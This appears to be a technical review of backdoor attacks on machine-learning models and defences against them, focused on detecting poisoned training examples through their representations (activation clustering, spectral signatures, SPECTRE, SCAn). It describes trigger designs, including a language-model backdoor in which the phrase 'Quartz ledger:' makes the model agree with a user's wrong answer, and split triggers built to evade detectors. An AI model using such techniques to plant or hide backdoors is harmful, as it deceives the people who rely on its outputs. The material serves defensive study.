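# Detecting dormant backdoors in trained models: anomaly detection in representation space and adversarial testing

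## Backdoors, triggers and what a defender can inspect

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. The trigger is the pattern, phrase or circumstance that activates the backdoor, and the payload is the behaviour that results. Until a trigger appears, the backdoor is dormant, meaning that it is present in the model but does not affect the output. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

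The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first backdoor attack by data poisoning to 2017, when Gu and colleagues built BadNets, an image classifier that misread any picture bearing a small patch. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, list triggers as varied as a yellow sticker that made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, glasses that changed the identity a face-recognition system reported, and "dead" code, which never runs, inserted into programs that a model had to analyse.

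### A plane and a phrase

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with ten labels and 5,000 training images per label. They turned one pixel near the bottom right of some plane pictures grey, labelled those pictures "bird" and added them to the training set. Each is a poisoned example, a training example altered to teach the model to link a trigger to a payload. Here the trigger is the grey pixel, which a viewer could mistake for a bit of cloud, and the payload is the label "bird". With 500 poisoned images, the trained classifier labelled 89.8% of planes with the grey pixel as birds. With 250, it labelled 74.2% of them as birds. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was about 92.3% in both cases, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data, so an owner who checked only ordinary images would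 have had little reason to suspect a backdoor.

The language-model example comes from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). Khilar fine-tuned small open models, continuing their training on a narrower task, to name the correct capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. Asked for the capital of Peru by a user who thinks it is Quito, the model answers Lima. If the same question begins with the trigger phrase, "Quartz ledger:", it answers Quito. The payload is agreement with whatever the user suggested, so the harmful output differs from question to question and no single suspicious string reveals it. Khilar also trained the model on near misses such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", always with honest answers, so a detector cannot pass the test just by finding that some opening phrase was special.

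Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this kind of behaviour as a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output, *θ* the model's weights and *T* the trigger. The model assigns a probability to each possible output. These probabilities follow the target distribution *p*ᵗ when the input contains the trigger, and the baseline distribution *p*ᵇ when it doesn't. The distribution covers ten labels for the plane classifier and possible answers for the capital-city model. Real models follow the formula only roughly. The plane classifier still labelled one marked plane in ten as something other than a bird, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger phrase are sometimes enough to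 activate a backdoor.

If no test input contains *T*, every output comes from the lower line of the formula, and more testing of the same sort only gives a better estimate of *p*ᵇ. Guessing the trigger is not much help either. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 of them. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length. A defender also does not know how long the trigger is.

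### Weights, layers and representations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its own table of numbers, applies a simple fixed function and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in the tables are called weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps until the network's outputs are close to the answers in the training data, and after that the weights normally stay fixed. The lists passed between layers are called activations, and they change with each input.

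An input's representation at a given layer is the list of numbers that the network computes for it there. If the list has 64 numbers, they can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 64-dimensional space, which researchers call the latent space or representation space. Distances and directions in this space have some meaning, since inputs that the network processes similarly tend to lie close together.

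Early layers of an image network mostly respond to edges, as Tran and colleagues note, while later layers carry the "high level" features that determine the classification. Adding one grey pixel to a picture of a plane barely changes the image, but by the last layer of a poisoned network the two versions must differ enough to produce different labels. Somewhere between the input and that layer, the pixel has come to affect the classification more than the wings do. A defender looking for a trigger's effect therefore has reason to inspect late representations as well as pixels.

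Language models work similarly, with one vector, or list of numbers, per token. Khilar describes the residual stream as a running vector that every layer reads from and writes to. As a word's vector moves through the layers, it picks up information from the words before it, so the final word of the Peru question has a different representation when "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question.

The weights contain the mechanism that implements the backdoor even when it is dormant, but the activations produced when it fires exist only while the network processes a triggered input. A defender who has only clean inputs can therefore record activations indefinitely without seeing any from a firing backdoor.

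### Adversarial examples and ordinary errors

Like a backdoor trigger, an adversarial example uses a small change in the input to produce a wrong output. But the attacker computes this change after training, to exploit a weakness that training accidentally left in a model nobody has tampered with. NIST classes this as an evasion attack, separate from poisoning, which takes place during training. The change usually works on one input, whereas a backdoor trigger, as Goldblum and colleagues explain, works on any input and on any model trained on the same poisoned data. They acknowledge that some adversarial changes can cover many inputs or transfer between models, but these are less effective.

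Researchers who know the trigger can determine whether a backdoor causes the error by applying the same change to inputs for a cleanly trained network. When Tran and colleagues did this with the grey pixel, the clean network misclassified only 1.2% of the marked planes as birds. Defences against adversarial examples also do not carry over easily to backdoors. Adversarial training protects a network against changes up to a certain size, and a single pixel that may take any value can far exceed that limit.

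Ordinary errors are not deliberately planted. A clean CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 7% of test images, but no one can cause those errors at will by adding a mark to an image. Similarly, a language model may sometimes agree with a user's wrong guess without anyone having trained it to do so. Ordinary errors can, however, be miscounted as backdoor successes. In another of Tran and colleagues' attacks, which used "cat" as the target label, a clean network already classified 8.0% of the marked images as cats. After they removed the suspect examples and retrained the poisoned network, it still classified 8.3% as cats, but this was so close to the clean network's rate that it was no evidence of a surviving backdoor.

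Goldblum and colleagues describe owners who plant secret input patterns in their own models as watermarks, so that they can later prove that someone stole the model. These watermarks use the same mechanism as malicious backdoors, so detecting the mechanism does not reveal who put it there or why.

### Two routes in

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training data, which NIST calls backdoor poisoning, or by changing the weights directly, which it calls model poisoning. With poisoned data, the victim may do all the training in good faith. Tran and colleagues assumed this setting, in which the attacker supplies some of the examples and never touches the model. In a "clean-label" attack, the poisoned examples have correct labels, which makes them harder for a person to spot.

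Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attacker who controls a language model's training and uploads the finished model to a public repository. Another attacker leaves poisoned documents on the web, where developers may collect them as training data. A well-meaning developer may also include poisoned data by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow. If so, the poisoned share of a very large training set can be tiny.

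The evidence a defender can find depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Data poisoning leaves examples that a defender can look for if they still have the training set. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that changing the weights directly may leave no clear trace in the data. In that case, even a perfect search of the training set would find nothing.

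### What the defender holds

Every detection method assumes a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and what the defender has available. The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters a great deal, because an adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the backdoor to evade it. Four things matter on the defender's side.

If the attacker poisoned the training data, the training set contains the poisoned examples with their triggers visible, and a defender who has it can compare thousands of examples that share a label. But people who download a finished model rarely receive its training set. Goldblum and colleagues note that methods that depend on inspecting the training data fail altogether when someone else did the training.

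Whoever runs the model can inspect the live inputs that users send. *TED++* (2025) compares screening these inputs to a firewall for deployed models. The defender can examine a real trigger this way, but only once the attacker is using it. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) adds that such methods may mistake the model's natural uncertainty for the effect of a backdoor.

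A defender who has a suspect model's weights can run it on any input, record its activations and calculate how its output would respond to small changes. This is called white-box access. With black-box access, a defender can only send inputs and read outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the defender has the model files but doesn't know the trigger or the payload, and has no collection of prompts that sets off the backdoor. Papers use these access terms differently, so it is safer to check exactly what the defender has. Abbasi and colleagues also count access to the training data as white-box, while *ToxScreen* (2026), a paper on poisoned language models, uses "grey-box" for methods that read internal representations without the training data.

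A **trusted reference model** is usually the base model that the suspect model's makers say they fine-tuned. Subtracting the reference's weights from the suspect's, ΔW = W − W_ref, leaves exactly what fine-tuning changed. Khilar's method examines this difference without running the suspect. It assumes the auditor has the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which show what ordinary changes look like. A backdoor that was already in the base model and that fine-tuning left unchanged cancels out in the subtraction, so the difference does not reveal it.

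### Three questions

Detectors also differ in what they judge, which may be a training example, a live input or a whole model.

| Question | What the defender needs | What can follow from a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Is this training example poisoned? | The training data and, for methods that use representations, a network to compute them | Remove the example and retrain |
| Is this input triggered? | Live inputs and the running model | Refuse the input or send it for review |
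| Is this model backdoored? | The weights, or at least the ability to query the model; for some methods a reference model | Reject the model, repair it or look for the trigger |

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) groups the top two rows as "data-level" defences. They are worth separating because a defender checking training data has labels, thousands of other examples for comparison, and plenty of time, while a defender checking live traffic must judge a single input quickly.

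Evidence about the training data, the model or its live traffic seldom settles questions about the other two. Finding poisoned examples does not prove that the model has a backdoor, since it may have learned the link between trigger and behaviour weakly or not at all. Clean training data does not rule out a backdoor, because someone may have changed the weights later. A week of live traffic without an alarm may mean only that no attacker used the trigger. A trigger that reliably works when a defender tries it is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the model's behaviour depends on the trigger. The defender can then screen inputs for it.

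### The basic measurements

Researchers evaluate a backdoored model by its attack success rate and its clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. Tran and colleagues tested 1,000 marked planes, so their rate of 89.8% means the network labelled 898 of them as birds, compared with 12 for a clean network. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Khilar used 96 prompts for each measurement and obtained an attack success rate near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88, which is 84 or 85 correct answers. A defender can measure an unfamiliar model's clean accuracy straight away, but measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, so in practice only researchers who planted the backdoor or defenders who have already found it can do so.

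The remaining measures describe the detector. Suppose a training set contains 5,000 genuine bird pictures and 250 poisoned plane pictures, and a detector flags 200 of the planes and 100 of the birds. Its true positive rate is 200/250, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 100/5,000, or 2%. A third of the flagged pictures are clean despite the low false positive rate, because clean pictures outnumber poisoned ones 20 to 1.

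Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above a threshold, so both rates depend on where the defender sets it. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two poisoned items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The poisoned item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scored at random would average 0.5, and a perfect one would reach 1. The AUROC does not show which threshold to use, and in this example any threshold low enough to catch both poisoned items also flags the clean item at 0.6.

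## Finding poisoned training examples by their representations

A defender who still has the training set can run every example through the trained network and record its representation. In the plane-and-bird attack with 250 poisoned images, the "bird" class has 5,250 representations, and the defender has to find the 250 that come from images of planes. The defender does not know what the trigger looks like or whether there is one.

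### Same label, different reasons

The trained network labels both real birds and marked planes as "bird", but for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that it recognises a bird by features typical of birds, whereas for a marked plane it detects the features of a plane together with the trigger. That difference should appear in the activations.

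Training should also enlarge the difference. Tran and colleagues explain that the trigger alone strongly indicates the label, so weights that boost its signal reduce the training error.

The same statistical methods do much worse on raw pixels. Bird pictures vary so much in background, pose and colour that a single grey pixel is hard to detect. Tran and colleagues could not detect the pixel from the raw images even after they turned off the random flips and shifts normally applied to training pictures, which would have moved it around. Chen and colleagues poisoned a tenth of each class in a set of handwritten digits, then tried to sort the images into clean and poisoned. They got 58.6% right using raw pixels and 99.97% right using the representations. The gap narrowed when they poisoned a third of each class, because accuracy on raw pixels rose to 90.8%.

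### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, works without any data known to be clean. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, feeds the training examples back through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer. Using this layer alone worked better on the digits than using all the layers, probably because the simple features in the early layers have little to do with the poison.

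The defender then handles each class separately. Each example's activations may form a very long list of numbers, and distances between such long lists are a poor guide to which examples belong together. Chen and colleagues therefore compress each list to ten numbers by independent component analysis, which finds directions along which the data vary independently of one another. Compressing to six or fourteen numbers gave much the same results.

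The next step is k-means clustering with k = 2. The algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

But k-means with k = 2 returns two clusters whether or not the class contains any poison, so the defender still has to decide if one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

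- **Relative size.** Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison split 15 to 85. A defender who believes that an attacker could have poisoned at most a certain share of a class can suspect any cluster smaller than that.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means that two clusters describe the class well, which suggests poison.
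- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples left out. Real birds should come back mostly as birds, and marked planes mostly as planes. The score is the number of examples that receive their given label divided by the number that receive the most common other label, and a score below 1 indicates poison.

The first two tests take little compute but give ambiguous results. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 30% of a class of warning signs, the clusters held 29% and 71% of the examples, almost the same as the 30–70 split for clean images of the digit 4. Silhouette scores also overlapped, with two poisoned classes at 0.09 and 0.10 and clean ones as high as 0.11. Reclassification requires training another network, but it separated the cases clearly. Every poisoned class scored 0.13 or less, and every clean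 class scored at least 3.5.

The clustering sorted every example correctly on road signs, where the trigger was a yellow note stuck to a stop sign, and on film reviews, where it was the signature "travelerthehorse". The review experiment also showed how a cluster can expose the trigger. The most characteristic words in the suspect cluster of 479 supposedly negative reviews included the signature, "good" and "fun".

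Chen and colleagues also tested whether variety within a class might cause the method to make errors. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and added poisoned 4s, 5s and 6s, and accuracy stayed at 99.9%. They suggest that poisoned 4s keep some resemblance to ordinary 4s because the network must still tell a clean 4 from a clean 7. Training did not require the network to separate 7s from 8s once they shared a label.

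Repairing the digit classifier took 14 more passes of training over the poisoned examples with their true labels restored, compared with 80 passes over the full data to train from scratch. On the digits reported, error rates fell from around 33% to below 2%.

All of these tests poisoned at least about a tenth of the target class. On the road signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant the backdoor with 10% poison or less. Five poisoned images among 5,000 would be much harder to find, because k-means reduces the distances to its centres more by splitting a broad cloud of clean points in half than by isolating a few outliers, unless those outliers are very far away.

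### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues dispense with clusters and look for a single direction in which the poisoned examples stand out. For each class, the defender:

1. computes the average representation and subtracts it from every example's representation, so that the class is centred on zero;
2. finds the direction *v* along which the centred points are most spread out, known as the top singular vector;
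3. scores each example by its squared distance from the centre along *v*;
4. removes the examples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.

The defender then trains a new network from scratch on what is left. If *R*(*xᵢ*) is the representation of example *i* and *R̂* the class average, the score is

$$
\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2 .
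$$

The method depends on the poisoned examples producing the widest spread in the class. Singular values measure spread along successive directions, beginning with the widest. Tran and colleagues found top singular values of 1,194, 1,116 and 968 for clean birds. After they added the marked planes, the values were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The second and third of these are close to the first and second for clean birds, as if the planes had added one new, wide direction and left the others nearly unchanged. Adding marked cars to cats similarly raised the top value from 1,017 to 1,884.

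#### When one direction is enough

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which this works. Let *D* be the distribution of clean representations in a class, with mean *μ_D*, and *W* the distribution of poisoned ones, with mean *μ_W*. A share *ε* of the class is poisoned, where *ε* is less than one half. Suppose also that neither group has a variance greater than *σ*² in any direction. Their lemma states that if

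$$
\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},
$$

then some threshold along *v* separates the groups, with less than a share *ε* of each on the wrong side.

The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed class, the table that gives its variance in every direction. Writing Δ for the difference between the means,

$$
\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.
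$$

The first two terms are the ordinary spread within the groups, which together contribute at most *σ*² in any direction. The third is the extra spread that comes from having two centres, and it lies entirely along the line joining them. Since *v* is the direction of greatest total variance, the variance along *v* must be at least as large as the variance along Δ. This gives

$$
\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\langle v,\Delta\rangle^2 ,
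$$

where ⟨*v*, Δ⟩ is the distance between the two means measured along *v*. When the lemma's condition holds, *σ*² is at most *ε*‖Δ‖²/6. Substituting this and rearranging shows that ⟨*v*, Δ⟩² is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², and therefore at least 4*σ*²/*ε*. So the means lie at least 2*σ*/√*ε* apart along *v*.

The last step uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean. Here, at most a share *ε* of either group lies more than *σ*/√*ε* from its own mean along *v*, so a cut between the two means separates nearly all the points. The full proof also accounts for the defender measuring distances from the centre of the mixed class, which is slightly displaced from the clean centre.

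The condition becomes harder to meet as poison gets rarer, which matters for very large training sets, where the poisoned share may be tiny. With *σ* = 1, the means must be at least √120 (about 11) apart for 5% poison and √6,000 (about 77) apart for 0.1%. A version of the lemma for finite samples replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises these distances to about 14 and 100. The number of examples it needs also grows in proportion to 1/*ε*.

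The condition is sufficient for separation but not necessary, as a rough check using Tran and colleagues' figures for the birds suggests. The spread they measured appears to come from the attack with 500 marked planes, in which case the planes made up one eleventh of the enlarged class. Adding them shifted the class average by 6.2, so the planes' own average was about 68 from the birds'. The clean birds' widest spread corresponds to a *σ* of about 17, for which the lemma requires a distance of about 137. The planes were only about half that far away, but the method still removed nearly all of them.

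#### The CIFAR-10 results of 2018

One round of removal left 57 of the 250 marked planes among the birds in one test and 7 of 500 in another. After Tran and colleagues retrained the network, how often it labelled marked planes as birds fell from 74.2% to 2.0% in the first test and from 89.8% to 1.5% in the second, close to the clean network's 1.2%.

More poison generally survived where the backdoor worked less well. Among the attacks that added 5% poison, the method left 24 poisoned images when the attack had succeeded 83.3% of the time, and 7 to 14 in three attacks with success rates between 88.8% and 89.8%. An attack with an 87.8% success rate was an exception, with only one image left. The method left none where the success rate was 97.9% or higher. This pattern is expected if training creates the trace, because a trigger that influences the label less also influences the representations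 less. The remaining poisoned images did little harm in these experiments. The 57 surviving planes were about 1% of the remaining bird class, too few to plant the backdoor again.

The defender has to guess *ε*. For a guess of 250 poisoned images, the procedure removes 375 examples from every class, because the defender does not know which one the attacker chose. In the bird class, that meant 193 marked planes and 182 genuine birds. The other nine classes would lose 3,375 clean images, bringing the total loss to about 7% of the clean training set. For a guess of 500, the loss would be about 14%. The retrained networks were still about as accurate as before, at 92.6% to 92.7% on ordinary test images. If the guess is too low, some poisoned images are certain to remain. The procedure removes the same number of examples even if the data were clean all along, and it never reports that a dataset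 is clean.

Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied class by merging cats and dogs into "pets" and planting marked cars in it. All the marked cars were removed in each of eight runs, even though the merged class's wider natural spread should make a given shift harder to detect. When they reversed the attack and labelled marked pets as cars, between 0 and 6 poisoned images remained. Attack success after retraining was 0.3% or less in all cases. Together with Chen and colleagues' results on merged digits, this suggests that variety within a class does not necessarily prevent detection, at least when the poisoned examples come from a different class and number in the hundreds.

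### Poison outside the widest direction

The spectral method fails if the poison causes less variation in its own direction than clean examples show in some other direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this is common. In their version of the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, 125 poisoned images gave a 63% success rate. The spectral method removed the backdoor completely when there were 512 or more poisoned images, but failed when there were between 64 and 256. In that range it was worse than no defence, because it discarded clean examples and so increased the share of poison in what remained. Tran and colleagues had succeeded with 250 poisoned images, so the number at which the method fails evidently varies between attacks and training runs.

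An attacker can also keep the poison from showing up along the direction of greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues divided the poisoned images into two or three groups, marked each group with a different pixel, and used all the pixels together at test time. Each group leaves its own, weaker trace in the representations. With two pixels and 10% poison, the spectral method missed most of the poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time.

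A two-dimensional example shows the problem and SPECTRE's solution. Suppose clean points have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and 5% of the points are poisoned and lie 5 units higher than the rest. The poisoned points raise the vertical variance from 1 to about 2.2, but the horizontal variance is 100. The top singular vector is therefore horizontal, and the poisoned points don't stand out along it. If the defender first divides every horizontal coordinate by 10, the clean points vary equally in both directions. The vertical direction now has the most variance, and the poisoned points lie five standard deviations from the clean centre along it.

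This rescaling is called whitening, and it requires the mean and covariance of the clean points, which the defender cannot compute directly from a contaminated class. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would make the class's variance equal in every direction, so the direction that contains the poison would not stand out. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimator, which recovers the mean and covariance of the majority even when an adversary has placed a share *ε* of the points. The estimator's guarantee assumes that the clean points follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

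It also needs on the order of *d*²/*ε*² points for representations of *d* numbers. Hayase and colleagues had only 5,000 images per class, far too few for representations of 4,096 numbers. SPECTRE therefore begins by projecting the representations onto the *k* directions of greatest spread. If *k* is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison, and if *k* is too large, it includes directions where the clean data are badly behaved. Setting *k* to 60 could make the method fail, so Hayase and colleagues added a separate algorithm to choose it.

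After whitening, SPECTRE needs a score for each example. The squared distance from the centre counts all directions equally and dilutes a trace that lies in only one of them. The squared distance along the top direction misses poison that lies in several. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, had devised a score between these extremes for outliers in general. In SPECTRE's version, the score for a whitened representation *h* is

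$$
\tau = \frac{h^{\top} Q_\alpha h}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q_\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right),
$$

where Σ̃ is the covariance of all the whitened points, *I* is the covariance that clean whitened points should have, and ‖Σ̃‖₂ is the largest variance in any direction. The score is a weighted sum of squared distances along the different directions, with more weight on those where the variance exceeds 1. The setting *α* controls how steeply the weight rises. At *α* = 0 all directions count equally, and as *α* grows without limit only the top one counts. Hayase and colleagues used *α* = 4, which gives the top direction e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with variance 1. The name comes from a quantity in quantum physics that appears in the optimisation problem behind the formula, and the method has nothing to do with quantum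 computers.

Hayase and colleagues counted the poisoned images left after removing the 1.5*εn* highest scores, where *n* is the number of clean images in the class:

| Attack | Poisoned images | *α* = 0 (all directions equal) | *α* = 4 | Top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Every column uses whitened representations, so the differences come from the scoring alone. The intermediate setting did best or tied for best in each row, though it still missed 30 of the 250 images in the two-pixel attack. For the one-pixel attack, Hayase and colleagues report that retraining after SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every poisoning level they tried. Like the spectral method, SPECTRE needs a guess at *ε*, which it uses to compute the robust estimate and to decide how many examples to remove.

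### Testing for one group or two

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) use information from the other classes to tackle the same problem. Their method, SCAn (statistical contamination analyser), treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which all examples in a class share, and a variation, which differs between examples. For pictures of faces, the identity is the features of one person's face, and the variation includes lighting, pose and expression. Tang and colleagues assume that variation follows the same distribution in all classes, since different people smile and turn their heads in similar ways. A defender can then apply what they learn about variation in one class to the rest.

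A clean class should look like one identity with variation around it, and a poisoned class like two identities with the same variation around each. To tell them apart, SCAn first estimates the covariance of the variation, *S*, from a small set of images known to be clean. For each class in the training set, it then finds the best single centre, *μ*, and the best division into two groups with centres *μ*₁ and *μ*₂. The division begins at random and improves in rounds, much as in k-means. Finally, SCAn calculates how much better two centres fit than one:

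$$
J = \sum_{r} \Big[(r-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1}(r-\mu) - (r-\mu_{j})^{\top} S^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big],
$$

where *r* runs over the representations in the class and *μ_j* is the centre of the group to which *r* belongs. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ measures distance in units of the normal variation in each direction, which has the same effect as SPECTRE's whitening.

In one dimension, suppose *S* = 1 and a class has eight examples at 0 and two at 5. With a single centre, at 1, the squared distances add up to 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40. With two centres, at 0 and 5, they add up to zero, so *J* is 40. Splitting a clean class also improves the fit somewhat, so SCAn compares each class's *J* with the median over all classes and flags classes that are far from it. SCAn can therefore identify a class as clean, which the spectral method cannot do.

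Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering on 1,376 backdoored networks that classified German road signs into 43 types. Each method had to identify the class the attacker had targeted. At a true positive rate of 95%, neither flagged any clean classes when the trigger worked on every kind of sign. On an attack they designed to make clean and poisoned representations harder to separate, activation clustering flagged 77.5% of clean classes and SCAn flagged 0.15%. They gave no figures for spectral signatures, which they described as a special version of activation clustering. That description is loose, since the spectral method ranks examples along one direction instead of clustering them.

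SCAn's main extra requirement is clean data. Tang and colleagues usually used an amount equal to 1% to 10% of the dataset, but found that 0.3% could be enough and that the method tolerated some poison in the supposedly clean set, up to about 17% of each class. SCAn has more trouble when an attacker targets many classes at once, because the median then no longer represents a clean class. With 1% clean data, it began to miss targets when there were eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. More clean data helped as long as the attacker targeted fewer than half the classes. Above that, the attack itself began to fail. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 76.3% to 71.1% and the triggers worked only 58.4% of the time.

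The assumption of shared variation is most plausible for faces and road signs, where camera angle and lighting affect every class in much the same way. Tang and colleagues also obtained good results on ImageNet, where the objects are much more varied, but they tested only image classifiers.

### Tests by other researchers

Chen, Tran, Hayase and Tang each led the evaluation of a method they helped invent, so tests by others are a useful check, although researchers who propose an attack have an interest in seeing defenses fail. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes an attack on distillation, which condenses a training set into a small number of synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples on a dataset of photographed house numbers but not on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third image dataset never exceeded 50%. SCAn could not reliably identify the targeted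 class. These failures may not carry over to ordinary training sets, because condensed datasets have unusually few examples per class from which to calculate statistics.

Repeated training also gives any poison that escapes removal more chances to take effect. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) studies federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model on their own data and send only updates to a central server. Wang and colleagues adapted SPECTRE to filter each computer's contributions. With 3% of the computers malicious, SPECTRE resisted the attack longest of the defences they compared, but over 12,000 rounds of training the attack success rate approached 100% under all of them. A little poison got through in each round, and the model gradually learned the backdoor from it. Wang and colleagues therefore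 periodically trained a second model from scratch on filtered contributions and stopped its training before it could learn the backdoor.

In the most detailed recent test of spectral signatures, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), Le, Le-Cong and colleagues poisoned models that write short descriptions of Python functions, so that they described any function containing a trigger as loading safely from disk. They used three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger inserts the same useless line of code every time, a grammatical trigger generates a different useless line according to set rules, and an adaptive trigger renames variables to suit the surrounding program. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned.

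Earlier work on code models had settled on a standard version of the method, which scores examples along the top ten directions instead of one. Le and colleagues compared it with 28 combinations of settings, varying the number of directions, the share of data removed and the model that computed the representations. These are the attack success rates after removal and retraining:

| Trigger | Poison | Standard settings | Best settings found |
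|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.25% | 28.07% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.29% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 38.95% | 13.68% |

Le and colleagues count the standard settings as suboptimal in six of the nine cases, but their figures show better results with other settings in only five. In four of those five, the standard settings left the backdoor working nearly every time. The right-hand column overstates what a defender could achieve, because Le and colleagues chose the best settings after measuring how often each attack succeeded, which a defender can't do without the trigger.

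With 1% poison, attack success averaged 10.8% when Le and colleagues used ten or more directions and 97.8% when they used three or fewer. This fits Hayase and colleagues' finding that a small amount of poison tends to lie outside the widest direction. Le and colleagues recommend fewer directions at 5% and 10% poison, but the differences there are well within the margins of error. The defender also rarely knows the poisoning rate, and so can't easily tell which advice applies.

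Le and colleagues also question the usual practice of judging a removal method by the share of poisoned examples it finds. Across all settings, that share had only a weak rank correlation with the drop in attack success, 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The proportion of clean examples among those kept had a correlation of 0.76. This result needs checking, because once the poisoning rate and the amount removed are fixed, the second measure can be calculated from the first, and the two should rank settings almost identically. Yet Le and colleagues report large gaps between them even at a single poisoning rate. A defender can't calculate either measure without knowing which examples are poisoned.

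Le and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent code model with 1.5 billion weights, at 1% poison. Using fifty directions instead of ten halved the success rate of the adaptive trigger, from 25% to 12.5%, and of the grammatical trigger, from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still worked every time. In both grammatical runs, only about 4 in 10,000 of the examples left after removal were poisoned.

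## Flagging triggered inputs while a model runs

Most run-time detectors use a set of trusted inputs to describe how the model normally processes inputs, then measure how far its processing of each new input departs from that description. They can't rely on finding a group of inputs that stands out, as spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn do, because a model in use may receive only one triggered input.

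Methods that look for groups are poorly suited to checking inputs while a model runs. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that SCAn must collect about 50 triggered images before it can reliably detect more. By then, an attacker could have got past a login system dozens of times. SCAn also took 13.6 seconds per image in the paper's tests, because it recalculates the groups whenever a new image arrives.

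### A distance that accounts for correlation

The simplest score for a new input is the distance between its representation and the average of the trusted ones. But ordinary distance ignores the fact that activations vary together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If *h* is the new input's representation and *μ* and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted representations, then

$$
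d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)} .
$$

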